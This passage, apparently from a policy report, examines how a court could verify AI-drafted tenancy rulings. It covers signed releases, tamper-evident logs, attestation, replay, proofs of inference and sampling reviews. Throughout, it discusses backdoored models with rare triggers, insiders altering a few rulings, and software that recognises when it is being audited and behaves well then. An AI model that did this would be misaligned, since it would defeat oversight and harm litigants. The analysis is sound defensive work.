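The court would need about 15,000 cases to raise this to 95 per cent. Even then, it might dismiss a single changed result as a rounding error. If the court uses the same set of cases for years, the supplier's staff will probably learn what is in it, and an insider can pick a landlord who isn't in it. Old cases may never trigger a backdoor that responds to an odd phrase or a particular sum of money.

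The court should still keep the fixed set, because it allows a fair comparison between versions. It could also have the auditor add a few hundred recent cases that the supplier has never seen. An insider would then be more likely to be caught, though the chance would still be small if the trigger is rare.

### Release in stages and the way back

For the first two weeks, the new version writes the drafts in only 5 per cent of cases, or 40 a day. Few disputes will yet concern leases signed after 1 March, so the court can wait two weeks before using it fully. The software should choose the cases at random, because otherwise someone could decide which parties get which version. Missing paragraphs, or crashes like those from the CrowdStrike update, would show up quickly and affect few people. But a bias that appears in one draft in a hundred would affect only about four of the 400 drafts, and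 probably nobody would notice. An insider could also write a rule that takes effect only after the two weeks.

If an update goes wrong, the court needs the complete previous version, including its prompt, weights and drivers, ready to run. Under TUF, the server rejects an older list of files, so the key holders have to sign a new list that names the old files. They could prepare it alongside the update, so that the court doesn't have to find three people at short notice. Restoring the old software doesn't correct rulings that judges have already signed, so the court should record which version produced each draft so that judges can find and re-examine the affected rulings.

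### Urgent patches

This procedure takes about three weeks, which is too slow if attackers are already using a flaw in the court's software. An urgent route might require two signatures from different bodies and one night of tests. It should cover only the component with the flaw and never the model, prompts or search settings, because fixing a security flaw hardly ever requires a new rule about evidence. The court would log the patch at once, and the approval could expire after 14 days unless the full procedure confirms the patch.

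SLSA advises removing exceptions to a review rule because people abuse them. A court can't follow this completely, but the auditor can count how often each supplier uses the urgent route. To avoid scrutiny, an insider may exaggerate a minor flaw so that its fix qualifies as urgent, or add a second change to a genuine patch. Comparing two builds from the same source would not reveal the added change, so the second reader has to review even urgent patches.

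The court can also disconnect the drafting system for two days while people check the patch, an option that hospitals usually lack. About 1,600 drafts would be late, but judges could write the most urgent rulings themselves. For a flaw in the drafting system, this is often better than installing a patch that nobody has properly examined.

### Temporary access for administrators

An administrator who can log in to the server at any time can bypass all the safeguards above. Courts can reduce this risk by giving administrators no permanent access. If a disk fails, for example, the administrator requests access and gives a reason, a second person approves the request, and the system issues a password that expires after, say, two hours. The system records the commands and the screen, and sends the recording to a machine that the administrator cannot reach. Fujitsu's support staff worked under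 no such limits. Temporary passwords would also be less useful to an intruder who, like Delgatti, has stolen credentials.

The main drawback of requiring a second person is delay, especially at night, when that person may be asleep. Many organisations keep an emergency account for such cases, with the password in a sealed envelope or split between two people. The recordings contain confidential case files, so they need protection too.

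Someone also has to watch the recordings. If each of the 2,000 or more privileged sessions at Fujitsu had lasted an hour, an auditor would have needed about a year to review them all. An auditor who checks one in twenty sessions at random has a 5 per cent chance of seeing any one misuse. An administrator who misused access 20 times would have about a 64 per cent chance of being caught, if the auditor recognised the misuse. Checking at this rate is therefore a reasonable deterrent to repeated misuse, but would do little to deter someone from altering a single ruling.

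Industry standards are weak on controlling access to the machines that build software. The first draft of SLSA called for all such access to be approved, logged and audited, but version 1.2 mentions this only as a possible future addition. Someone outside the team that uses the access should administer the system that grants it and stores the recordings. A server administrator who uses two hours of approved access to install an altered kernel could also falsify later recordings and the hash that the server reports.

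## Proving which system produced a ruling

A tenant who loses a small claim may want to know whether the approved system drafted the ruling. An administrator can falsify the hash that the server reports, so the tenant needs evidence the administrator could not have faked.

When an AI system drafts a ruling in a tenant's case, the court could issue a receipt listing hashes of the release (the code, prompt, settings and model files), each document the model read and the finished draft, along with the random seed the model used. Tamper-evident logs, commitments, remote attestation and recomputing the draft can help the tenant check whether the receipt is true. These methods can show which system ran, but not whether it was fair. If the key holders approved a prompt that favours landlords, the ruling will be biased but its receipt will still be valid.

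### Logs that expose a deleted entry

An administrator can edit an ordinary log like any other file. The simplest protection is to chain the entries, so that each one contains the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256. If someone deletes entry 500, the hash in entry 501 no longer matches what comes before it. They could repair the chain by recalculating every later hash, which would take an ordinary computer about a second for a year's 200,000 entries. But the repair changes the last hash in the chain, and anyone who had noted the old one would see the difference. A chained log is therefore almost as easy to rewrite as an ordinary one unless copies of the last hash are held outside the court.

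To check a chain, the tenant would have to go through all of it, including entries about other people's cases. A hash tree avoids this. The program hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries:

root = H(H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)))

A tenant whose receipt is entry b can recalculate the root from the receipt, H(a), and the combined hash of c and d. With 200,000 entries, the tenant needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Deleting or changing any entry changes the root. A similar short list of hashes can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

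A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one root to the tenant and another to the auditor, so outsiders have to compare roots. The court could print each day's root on its rulings and send it to the bar association, the state audit office and a newspaper. Web browsers already use similar public logs to expose false website certificates. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017) proposes a version for confidential records that uses a public blockchain, a ledger copied across many unrelated computers, so that nobody can back-date an entry.

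The tenant has to trust the hash function and at least one person who kept an old root. However, a log preserves only what the software wrote in it, so an altered system could permanently record the approved release's hash in place of its own. The system could also leave a draft out of the log, so the program that judges use to open drafts should reject any that the log does not contain.

### Commitments

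A plain hash can reveal what it is supposed to hide. If the log contained the hash of "The tenant must pay", anyone could hash that sentence and its opposite and see which one matched. A commitment prevents such guessing by adding a long random number, r:

C = H(r, value)

The court publishes C immediately, and later reveals r and the value to people entitled to check them. Nobody can work out the value from C, and the court cannot find a different value that fits C.

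*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that authorities use commitments for automated decisions of all kinds. An authority would commit to its decision rule before it knew whose cases it would decide. For each case, it would then commit to the inputs and the outcome. If an oversight body later ordered it to open the commitments, it could not substitute a more respectable rule. This would stop an insider at the small-claims court from rewriting the prompt after seeing a particular landlord's case, although an insider who expected the case could still rewrite the prompt before the court committed to it.

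Courts could also use commitments for their most secret work. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system in which judges, law enforcement and companies publish commitments to surveillance actions. They can then prove to the public that they behaved consistently without revealing who was being watched.

### A draw that anyone can check

Commitments are especially useful for choosing a judge, because anyone can repeat the calculation on a home computer. Say that nine judges are eligible for case 118,204. At noon, the court publishes a numbered list of the judges, the numbers of all the cases waiting for one, and a commitment to a seed, a long random number that it keeps secret for now. That evening, a source outside the court's control produces a public value, such as the winning numbers of the national lottery. The court then reveals the seed, and anyone can calculate

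judge = 1 + (H(seed, public value, case number) mod 9)

where "mod 9" means the remainder after division by nine. A real hash can have 78 digits. If it were only 5,803,116, the remainder would be 6, and the seventh judge on the list would get the case.

Without the public value, the court could privately try seeds until one produced the judge it wanted, which would take about nine attempts on average. The seed is also needed, because whoever controlled the lottery could otherwise try to choose the judge. The case number gives each case its own result, and nobody can change the numbers to get a better result because the court has already published them.

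Lottery draws can also be rigged. Kroll and colleagues cite the American Hot Lotto game, where an employee of the association that ran it installed software on the computer that made the draws and used that software to buy winning tickets. They recommend mixing random values from several sources, including one supplied by the person the decision affects. The tenant and the landlord could each submit a number with their papers before the draw.

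The court could still cheat by refusing to reveal the seed. Once the public value is published, the court can calculate the result before anyone else, and if it dislikes the result it can claim that a disk failed and ask for a new draw. One such refusal would raise its chance of getting a particular judge from 11 to 21 per cent, or cut its chance of drawing a judge it wanted to avoid from 11 to about 1 per cent.

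Kroll and colleagues suggest that if someone refuses to open a commitment, an oversight body could punish the refusal and assume the worst about the hidden file. That makes sense for a secret decision rule, but when the hidden file is the seed for a random draw, it does not settle which judge should hear the case. It would be better to split the seed among five independent bodies in advance, so that any three of them can reconstruct it. The court could also use one seed for all the day's cases, so that refusing to reveal it would cancel hundreds of draws and be hard to hide.

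A system that balances workloads, as Poland's SLPS does, would also have to fix the order of the cases in advance, since each draw affects the next. A random draw also doesn't protect the list of judges from false entries. But because the court publishes the list at noon, a judge wrongly left off it has an afternoon to object.

### Looking for bias in past draws

If a court does not let people check how it randomly assigns cases, outsiders can only look for suspicious patterns in past assignments. Brazil's Supreme Court had repeatedly refused to disclose details of its assignment system, according to *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), which proposes an auditable alternative. The court did release data on the resulting assignments. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern, 2018) analysed 625,498 cases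 from 2008 to 2017. It tracked the court's 11 seats rather than individual justices, because a new justice inherits their predecessor's caseload.

In the most common of the 14 classes of case, one chair received 37,605 cases and another only 9,569, but a chair receives no ordinary cases while it is vacant or while its holder is president of the court. Marcondes and colleagues therefore estimated each available chair's chance of getting the next case. They took into account the chair's share of such cases since 2001, because the court says its program does so too. In 13 of the 14 classes, the chances differed between chairs by more than luck could explain, though in most classes the differences were small.

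This does not show that anyone rigged the draw. The court sends some cases directly to a chair that already has a related one, and the data did not identify these cases. The researchers also stress that such an analysis cannot establish whether the court assigned any individual case fairly.

*Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020), a study of São Paulo's small-claims courts, compared real case assignments with simulated random ones and found support for random assignment. But a test like this could easily miss a few rigged cases. If nine judges share 900 cases at random, each gets 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about nine. Five cases steered to a friendly judge would be hidden by that variation, even if they were the only ones anyone cared about.

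### What a chip can attest

Generating a draft with a language model takes far more computation than a draw, and few litigants could repeat the process. With remote attestation, they can instead rely on a signed report from the chip that ran the model.

The report depends on a chain of measurements. When the server starts, a small program built into the chip hashes the firmware and records the hash before running it. The firmware does the same for the operating-system kernel, the kernel for the application, and the application for the prompt and the model weights. The chip keeps the result in a register that programs cannot overwrite while the machine is running. They can only extend it:

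new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

The final value depends on everything that loaded and the order in which it loaded. An altered kernel can misreport whatever loads after it, but it cannot remove its own hash, because the firmware recorded that hash before the kernel started.

To check the server, the tenant's lawyer sends it a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and the value in the register, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that this key comes from a secret inside the machine. The random number shows that the report is new. The lawyer's software then compares the register value with the one that the approved release should produce.

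Many server chips can also run a program in encrypted memory that other programs, including the cloud host's hypervisor, can't access. The drafting system could create a secret signing key there, have the chip include the matching public key in its report, and sign every receipt with the secret key. The tenant would then have evidence that software with the right measurements had issued receipt 118,204.

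If staff can edit the system prompt in a database after the server starts, the register will not reflect their edits, so the court would have to load the prompt as part of the release. These measurements also do not cover the graphics processor, which needs its own protection and attestation. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that this requirement limits the method to certain chips and excludes Google's TPUs.

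A court may run a compressed copy of the model, so the measured weights may also differ from the ones the supplier signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) recommends making the compression reproducible, so that anyone can repeat it from the signed file and compare the results. Checking a random sample of the compressed file is much less likely to detect tampering. If someone altered ten blocks out of a million, checking 1,000 blocks would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of them.

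### When the operator owns the machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one widely used type of protected memory, explains that users must trust AMD, the chip's firmware and several cryptographic methods. They must also trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. In most clouds, the same company hosts the machine and runs the hypervisor, so the design assumes that the company's software may be hostile but that its staff will not attach equipment to the chips.

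That assumption may be reasonable for a bank renting servers from a large cloud company, which could lose thousands of other customers, but it is a poor one for a tenant who suspects the ministry if the ministry owns the server and has the key to the room. Volokh hoped that courts could adopt protections developed for other users with demanding security needs, but this one does not cover the threat that matters most to a court.

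In 2025 researchers broke the protection on Intel server chips by placing a device between the processor and its memory (cited in *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). An attacker who obtains a chip's signing key can issue convincing reports that the machine is running software it is not running.

A later attack required only software. AMD's chips derive their signing keys partly from the version of their firmware, so installing an update should shut out anyone who had broken an older version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret behind these keys from the first generation of chips with this design. A court could buy newer chips, but someone may break those too.

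Some proposals try to establish where a machine is and who is responsible for it. *Proof of Cloud* concerns evidence that a machine is running in a particular data centre, and *TEE Anchor* suggests that organisations endorse their own machines. An endorsement helps if the organisation is trustworthy, but when it comes from the operator, the tenant doubts exactly that. The court could instead put the server in a building run by another body, such as the state audit office. The ministry's administrators would have passwords but no access to the hardware, and the audit office's staff would have access to the hardware but no passwords. Tampering through the hardware would then require help from both groups.

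The AMD guide explains the limits of even a genuine report: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

### Running the case again

An auditor who distrusts the court's machine can run the case on another one. The auditor loads the approved release, gives it the documents and the seed listed on the receipt, and compares the new draft with the original. If both machines have the same hardware and software and add numbers in a fixed order, the drafts should be identical, and any difference is a sign of a fault or tampering.

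Exact replay is often impossible because rounding varies between machines. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a comparison that allows for this. To choose the next fragment of text, a model gives each candidate a score, the software adds random noise generated from the seed, and the highest total wins. An auditor with the same seed can recreate the noise exactly. The auditor's program then feeds the original draft through the model and calculates, for each fragment,

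gap = (highest total) − (total of the fragment in the draft)

The gap is zero where the two machines agree, small where rounding decided a near tie, and usually large where someone used a different model. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of fragments matched. After about 300 fragments, the average gap distinguished a model compressed to four bits from the genuine one almost perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues found it harder to detect a small change in temperature in a larger model when the two sides used different types of graphics processor.

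Replay takes fairly little computing time, because a model can often process a finished text three to five times faster than it can write one. An auditor could reasonably check all 800 drafts produced each day. But the average gap is a poor way to catch a small edit. An honest draft of 2,000 fragments might contain up to 40 harmless mismatches, and replacing "tenant" with "landlord" in one place might add only one more. The auditor should therefore also look at the largest gaps. Exact replay is much better at catching small edits, which is a good reason for a court to keep a second machine identical to the first.

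The auditor needs the confidential case file and the model's weights, and the supplier of a closed model might refuse to hand over the weights. Both machines could also have the same altered driver, and would then produce the same wrong draft.

The choice of seed also matters because, in a nearly balanced case, different seeds may produce drafts with different winners. An operator who could choose the seed could generate ten drafts, keep the one that favoured the landlord and record its seed on the receipt, and the draft would still replay perfectly. To prevent this, the court could derive the seed from a committed secret, a public value and the case number, as in the draw of a judge.

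### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof could satisfy the tenant without the supplier sharing the weights. The supplier publishes a commitment to the weights once. For each draft, it produces a file proving that the committed weights turned a particular input into a particular output. The file reveals nothing else about the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a system, called FlashProve.

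Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method would take a trillion small multiplications. The checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

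A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 300 million. If C contains an error, a random r drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly expose it. Proof systems apply more elaborate versions of this idea to the whole model. They usually derive the random numbers by hashing the supplier's commitments, so the supplier cannot choose numbers that would hide an error.

Until recently, such proofs took far too long to produce. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues reported that the zkLLM system needed 986 seconds of preparation and then 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A year later, FlashProve handled Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, at 110 fragments of text per second on one graphics processor, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). The overhead is 70 to 95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources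 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

*Sable* (2026) reports proofs for a model with 32 billion weights that are 40 to 64 times faster per weight and fragment than zkLLM's, partly because of a faster graphics processor. At its published rates, proving a text of 2,000 fragments would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds, but Sable does not yet hide the weights. The published systems compared in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each fragment.

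If the small-claims model read 20,000 fragments of filings and wrote 2,000 more, a system as fast as FlashProve would need 200 seconds per case. Two graphics processors working around the clock could then prove all 800 of the day's drafts. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because *Sable* notes that FlashProve works with texts of 1,024 fragments, much shorter than many case files. Longer texts take more work per fragment. Still, such proofs might soon be practical for a court that can wait overnight for them. As late as September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered such proofs, and judged the overhead too high for commercial use.

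A court might also have to change the model it runs. Song explains that systems like FlashProve prove the computations of an integer version of the model, which can give different answers from the version that suppliers normally run. A small-claims court could approve the integer version and use it for every case. Using it would also make exact replay easier, because sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order.

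Song's own system keeps the ordinary model and proves only random samples of its work. It took 450 seconds for a small model with 0.6 billion weights. Song designed it to catch suppliers that save money by using a cheaper model, and it also detects a swapped system prompt. By default, it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation or of the fragments. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving. An insider who changed one sentence of a ruling could go undetected under either limit, and Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output.

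*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only randomly chosen layers, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs even less computation. It stores the model's intermediate results in a hash tree and reveals a selection of them. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, while zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove a run of a model with 7 billion weights. But the supplier has to reveal some of the weights. Sampling is a sensible way to catch someone who cheats throughout a calculation, but a corrupt insider may need to change very little, which sampling could miss. For rulings, a court should prefer a proof of the whole calculation.

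A complete proof doesn't require the tenant to trust the operator, the chip or the building that houses it. The tenant still has to check that all their documents are among the committed inputs and that the draft in the proof is the one the judge received. Judges should correct drafts that are wrong, so the court should keep the original and mark the judge's changes. A supplier that put a backdoor in the weights before committing to them can still produce a valid proof for every draft, including those the backdoor altered.

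### Cryptography that the court can replace

Someone may challenge a ruling decades later, when the cryptography behind its receipt has become weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

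Newer methods can fail too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack did not affect any system in use. A court therefore cannot rely on choosing one good algorithm. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the US National Security Agency stressed in early December that being able to replace an algorithm matters as much as its strength. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, recommends systems whose individual schemes can be replaced quickly and encourages combining schemes based on different mathematics.

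The small-claims court could follow this advice by naming the algorithms in every log entry and signing each root in two different ways. If its hash function began to look weak, the court would have to rehash the old entries with a stronger one and give outsiders the new root before anyone could forge entries. After that, nobody could be sure which entries were genuine.

Attestation is harder to update because part of it is built into the hardware. AMD's protected memory signs its reports with elliptic-curve signatures, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. A court can change its log's signature scheme with a software update, but it may have to buy new servers to change the scheme its chips use.

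## Checking rulings without trusting the software

A court can check a ruling itself, whatever software produced it, much as election officials recount paper ballots. This check is useful even when the court has valid proof of which model drafted the ruling, because that model could still contain a backdoor.

### Software independence

Rivest and Wack (2006), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the US standards agency NIST, developed this idea for voting machines. They called a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result.

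*On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) recommends verifying the election results rather than the voting system. It explains the definition of software independence by supposing that an attacker can secretly replace every program in the system. If the attacker can then change who wins without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. A touchscreen machine that keeps only electronic records fails this test, because officials have nothing to compare the records with. A scanner that counts paper ballots passes, because voters mark the paper before the scanner reads it and officials can count a sample by hand.

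A voting system is strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong result without holding a new election, which paper ballots usually allow. Detection of a wrong result need not be certain. Some machines let people vote on a screen and then print a ballot for them to check. Rivest counts these as software-independent even though some voters never look at the printout, because he assumes that enough of them do.

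### What a court has in place of the ballot

A paper ballot records the voter's choice independently of the counting software, and everyone who counts the same ballots should get the same total.

A court file has the first property. The landlord and the tenant wrote their own filings and can keep copies, so they can show that a document is missing if an administrator removes it. The evidence also exists before the software drafts anything, as long as the court keeps the originals. Rivest gives the example of an electronic list of who has voted, which officials have to trust because there is no paper record behind it. An AI transcript of a hearing has the same problem if the court deletes the recording, because nobody can check whether a witness said "not".

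The written reasons are weaker evidence because the software produced them, more like a ballot that a voting machine prints for the voter to check. A reader can compare each quotation and citation with its source, but Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a reader cannot tell from a draft what it leaves out. Finding a missing fact, or a precedent that an edited search filter has hidden, requires redoing the work.

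To check a ruling properly, someone has to decide the case again from the file. This works well if the file clearly settles the case, for example because the landlord sued after the legal deadline. In a nearly balanced case, two honest judges may reach opposite results. Rivest accepts voting software that breaks ties in different ways, provided the law allows each result. By the same reasoning, a court could not object to any single ruling in a balanced case. But software that decided every such case for landlords would be badly biased, and the court could detect this only by comparing many rulings.

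### How many rulings to check

The small-claims court could pick some of its 200,000 rulings a year at random and give each file, without the draft, to another judge. It should pick them only after the drafts are in the tamper-evident log. Otherwise, altered software might detect which cases the court will check and produce sound drafts for those. Rivest has the same objection to test runs of voting machines, because someone could signal to malicious code that a test is under way.

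Assume for now that the reviewing judge always recognises an altered ruling. If someone has altered K of the N rulings and the court reviews n of them, the chance of missing every altered one is about

(1 − n/N)^K

For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the court needs

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

If 1,000 rulings are altered, this takes about 600 reviews. One judge working at the Brazilian pace of 8.6 rulings a day could finish them in 14 weeks. The scale that worried Volokh helps here, because about 600 reviews would also be enough for two million rulings if the same share were altered.

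If only 20 rulings are altered, the court needs about 28,000 reviews. That would keep 14 of its hundred or so judges busy all year, and they would find about three altered rulings on average.

### When honest reviewers disagree

In practice, a reviewer who reaches a different result can't tell whether someone has tampered with the ruling or the case was simply a close one. Suppose reviewers disagree with the untampered system in 10 per cent of cases. If someone reverses the outcome of 1,000 rulings, or 0.5 per cent of the total, reviewers will disagree with 90 per cent of those. The overall rate of disagreement becomes

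0.995 × 10% + 0.005 × 90% = 10.4%

The number of reviews needed to detect a rise from p₀ to p₁ is

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figure 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. To detect a rise from 10 to 10.4 per cent, the court needs about 35,000 reviews, a year's work for more than 17 judges. This assumes the court already knows the normal rate exactly. If it had to measure that rate in an earlier year, it would need about 70,000 reviews in each year.

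Reversing 20 rulings raises disagreement only to 10.008 per cent. Detecting that increase would take about 87 million reviews, more than 400 times the number of rulings.

A 10 per cent disagreement rate is plausible for routine questions. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked debt claims against seven legal requirements and agreed with each other 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Disagreement can be much higher on harder legal questions. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated on GPT-5 an experiment first run on professional judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the judges. If reviewers normally disagreed with the system in 30 per cent of cases, detecting 1,000 reversals would take about 325,000 reviews, more than the court's yearly total.

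The court can do far better if it looks for a particular bias. Suppose all 1,000 reversals favour companies in their 60,000 disputes with customers. Without tampering, reviewers' disagreements with the drafts should favour each side about equally, so reviewers would side with the customer against the draft in about 5 per cent of these cases. The reversals would raise that to 6.5 per cent, an increase the court could detect with about 1,400 reviews. The court has to choose the group and the direction in advance, because searching hundreds of groups will turn up some that look suspicious by chance.

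Exact replay avoids the problem of honest disagreement, but it also reproduces any backdoor in the approved model. Having judges re-decide randomly chosen cases can catch a backdoor with broad effects, such as a general tilt towards companies, but it is likely to miss one that fixes 20 rulings for a single landlord.

### A second system from another supplier

The court could instead have a second AI system decide every case and send a judge only those in which the two systems disagree. If they normally disagree in 10 per cent of cases, judges would re-decide about 20,000 a year. If nobody had tampered with the second system, about 18 of the landlord's 20 fixed rulings would be among those cases. A random sample of the same size would contain only about two. The judges would probably correct most of the 18 without learning that someone had tampered with the rulings.

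Rivest was sceptical about using several voting systems this way. He thought it would be hard to get different vendors to supply them, and the result would still depend on software. Courts can already choose between several AI suppliers, so finding different vendors is easier for them, but the dependence on software remains a problem. Both systems might use the same altered database or operating system, or run the same rented model under different brand names. A minister could also order changes to both. A different body should therefore run the second system on separate machines and receive filings directly from the parties.

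The court should compare outcomes rather than rely on the second system to report a problem. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), eight AI models acted as judges in cases where a lawyer's material contained a planted error. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9 per cent), but openly identified and rejected it in only 9 per cent, or 25 per cent when their instructions spelled out this duty. The models could consult the correct record, and some may have memorised the cases in training, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar tenancy dispute.

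The second system should also read the original file, not the first system's summary. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could spot out-of-date documents when an accompanying record had gaps. Several reviewers relied on the record and missed faults that they had caught from the documents alone. A warning that the record was incomplete largely fixed this in two of the models, but it also brought back their false alarms. One model, Gemma, never caught more than 5 of the 24 faults that the incomplete record concealed.

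### Reviews requested by the parties, and appeals

The tenant knows things about the dispute that a random reviewer doesn't, such as whether the landlord really sent a notice. A court could use this knowledge by letting any losing party ask, free of charge, for a judge to decide the case again without seeing the draft. If a tenth of losing parties asked, the court would again have about 20,000 reviews. If the 20 people cheated by the landlord asked at the same rate as everyone else, the chance that at least one of them would ask is 88 per cent, the same as the chance of catching one of their cases in a random sample of 20,000. If 30 per cent of them asked, the chance would be 99.9 per cent. A right to review is therefore better than a random sample of the same size only if wronged parties are more likely than others to use it.

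There is some evidence that litigants notice errors the signing judge missed. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* describes federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey who withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations and allegations. Lawfare reports that two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft faulty orders. An invented quotation is easy to recognise, but a fluent ruling that gives one document too little weight looks like an ordinary defeat.

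Many litigants will never ask for a review. Worledge and colleagues report that defendants respond in only 6 per cent of debt-collection cases in Los Angeles County. A corrupt insider would be less likely to be caught tampering with such cases, so the court should review more of them at random.

The parties' representatives can also check for tampering when they notice a suspicious pattern. Suppose a tenants' group asks the court to have reviewers re-decide all 40 of one landlord's cases. If reviewers normally disagree with the system in 10 per cent of cases, they should disagree in about four of these. If someone had reversed half of the rulings, the reviewers would disagree in about 20, which could hardly happen by chance. This check works only if the group suspects the right landlord, so the court should let people search its rulings by party.

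An appeal gives the case to another judge, who can normally correct the result. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recounts a case in which a lawyer filed invented precedents, the trial court relied on them, and a higher court set the order aside. But someone has to find an appeal worth the cost, which is unlikely in a dispute over a small deposit. An appeal court also sees one case at a time, and may defer to the first judge's view of the facts even if that view came from the software. If the appeal court uses the same drafting tool, it may repeat the error.

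### Whether people notice wrong AI advice

In the small-claims court, a judge already checks every draft before signing it. If judges reliably noticed wrong drafts, the court would hardly need the other checks. The closest experiment is by Worledge and colleagues, who worked with Los Angeles court staff on debt claims that the defendant had not answered. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, split them at random into two groups, and gave each student 12 cases with up to ten minutes for each. One group had an AI assistant that recommended whether to find each legal requirement satisfied and quoted the evidence. Each group produced 204 reviews.

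The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. Each group did 11 reviews of claims with fatal defects, and the assisted group rejected the claim in nine of them and the unaided group in eight. These numbers are too small to show much about serious defects. The assistant's mistakes were also accidental, whereas an insider could make it quote only the evidence that supports the wrong result.

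Working conditions in real courts are worse. The Los Angeles court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each of these cases, though the files average 55 pages. The court had granted all 92 requests for judgment that Worledge and colleagues examined, including six in which they found serious defects.

Judges do not always follow an algorithm's recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, and seeing it did not significantly change their error rates. The review found no sign so far that judges rely too much on such scores, and one study found that the scores' influence declined over time.

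This is good evidence that judges don't simply obey whatever a computer recommends. But a judge can reject a score in a moment, while rejecting a finished draft may mean an hour of writing. Unlike a score, a draft also contains arguments for its result.

A number or suggestion that judges see before deciding can influence their decision, an effect called anchoring. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges estimated damages for a serious injury. Those who had first ruled on whether the claim met a $75,000 minimum awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 for the others. *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026) found that even a street address influenced the figures judges chose in a study with 563 participants. The University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) reports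 fieldwork in China which found that prosecutors who saw an AI's recommended sentence first had great difficulty departing from it.

The largest trial of AI assistance for judges measured cases resolved and appeals, but did not test whether judges notice planted errors. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into three groups. The first received an AI assistant and training on how to use it, the second received the assistant but only a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. In districts with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3 per cent more cases, and appeals fell slightly. Appeals may have fallen because rulings were better or because the losing side found the reasons more convincing.

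None of these experiments gave judges complete draft rulings that someone had deliberately altered. Williams finds no body of evidence on how often people catch wrong output from legal AI, although New York's rules and guidelines on legal AI rely on careful human review. A court could run such an experiment by planting errors in draft rulings from closed cases and asking its judges to review them at their usual pace.

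### The judge's signature

The case for requiring a judge to sign is still strong. The judge sees every ruling, not just a sample, may have heard the parties in person, and can correct a wrong draft immediately. The judge also has a reputation and a legal duty at stake. If there is something wrong in a signed order, "that's the law", the American judge Scott Schlegel told Axios in *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026).

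Even inattentive judges can provide useful evidence if the court records which side each of their corrections favours. Suppose they notice only one in ten of 1,000 drafts that wrongly favour companies. That would add about 100 corrections in the customers' favour, and the court might well see the pattern. Nobody will see it if judges correct the drafts and no one records the changes. If only 20 rulings were rigged, the same judges would catch about two, too few to form a pattern.

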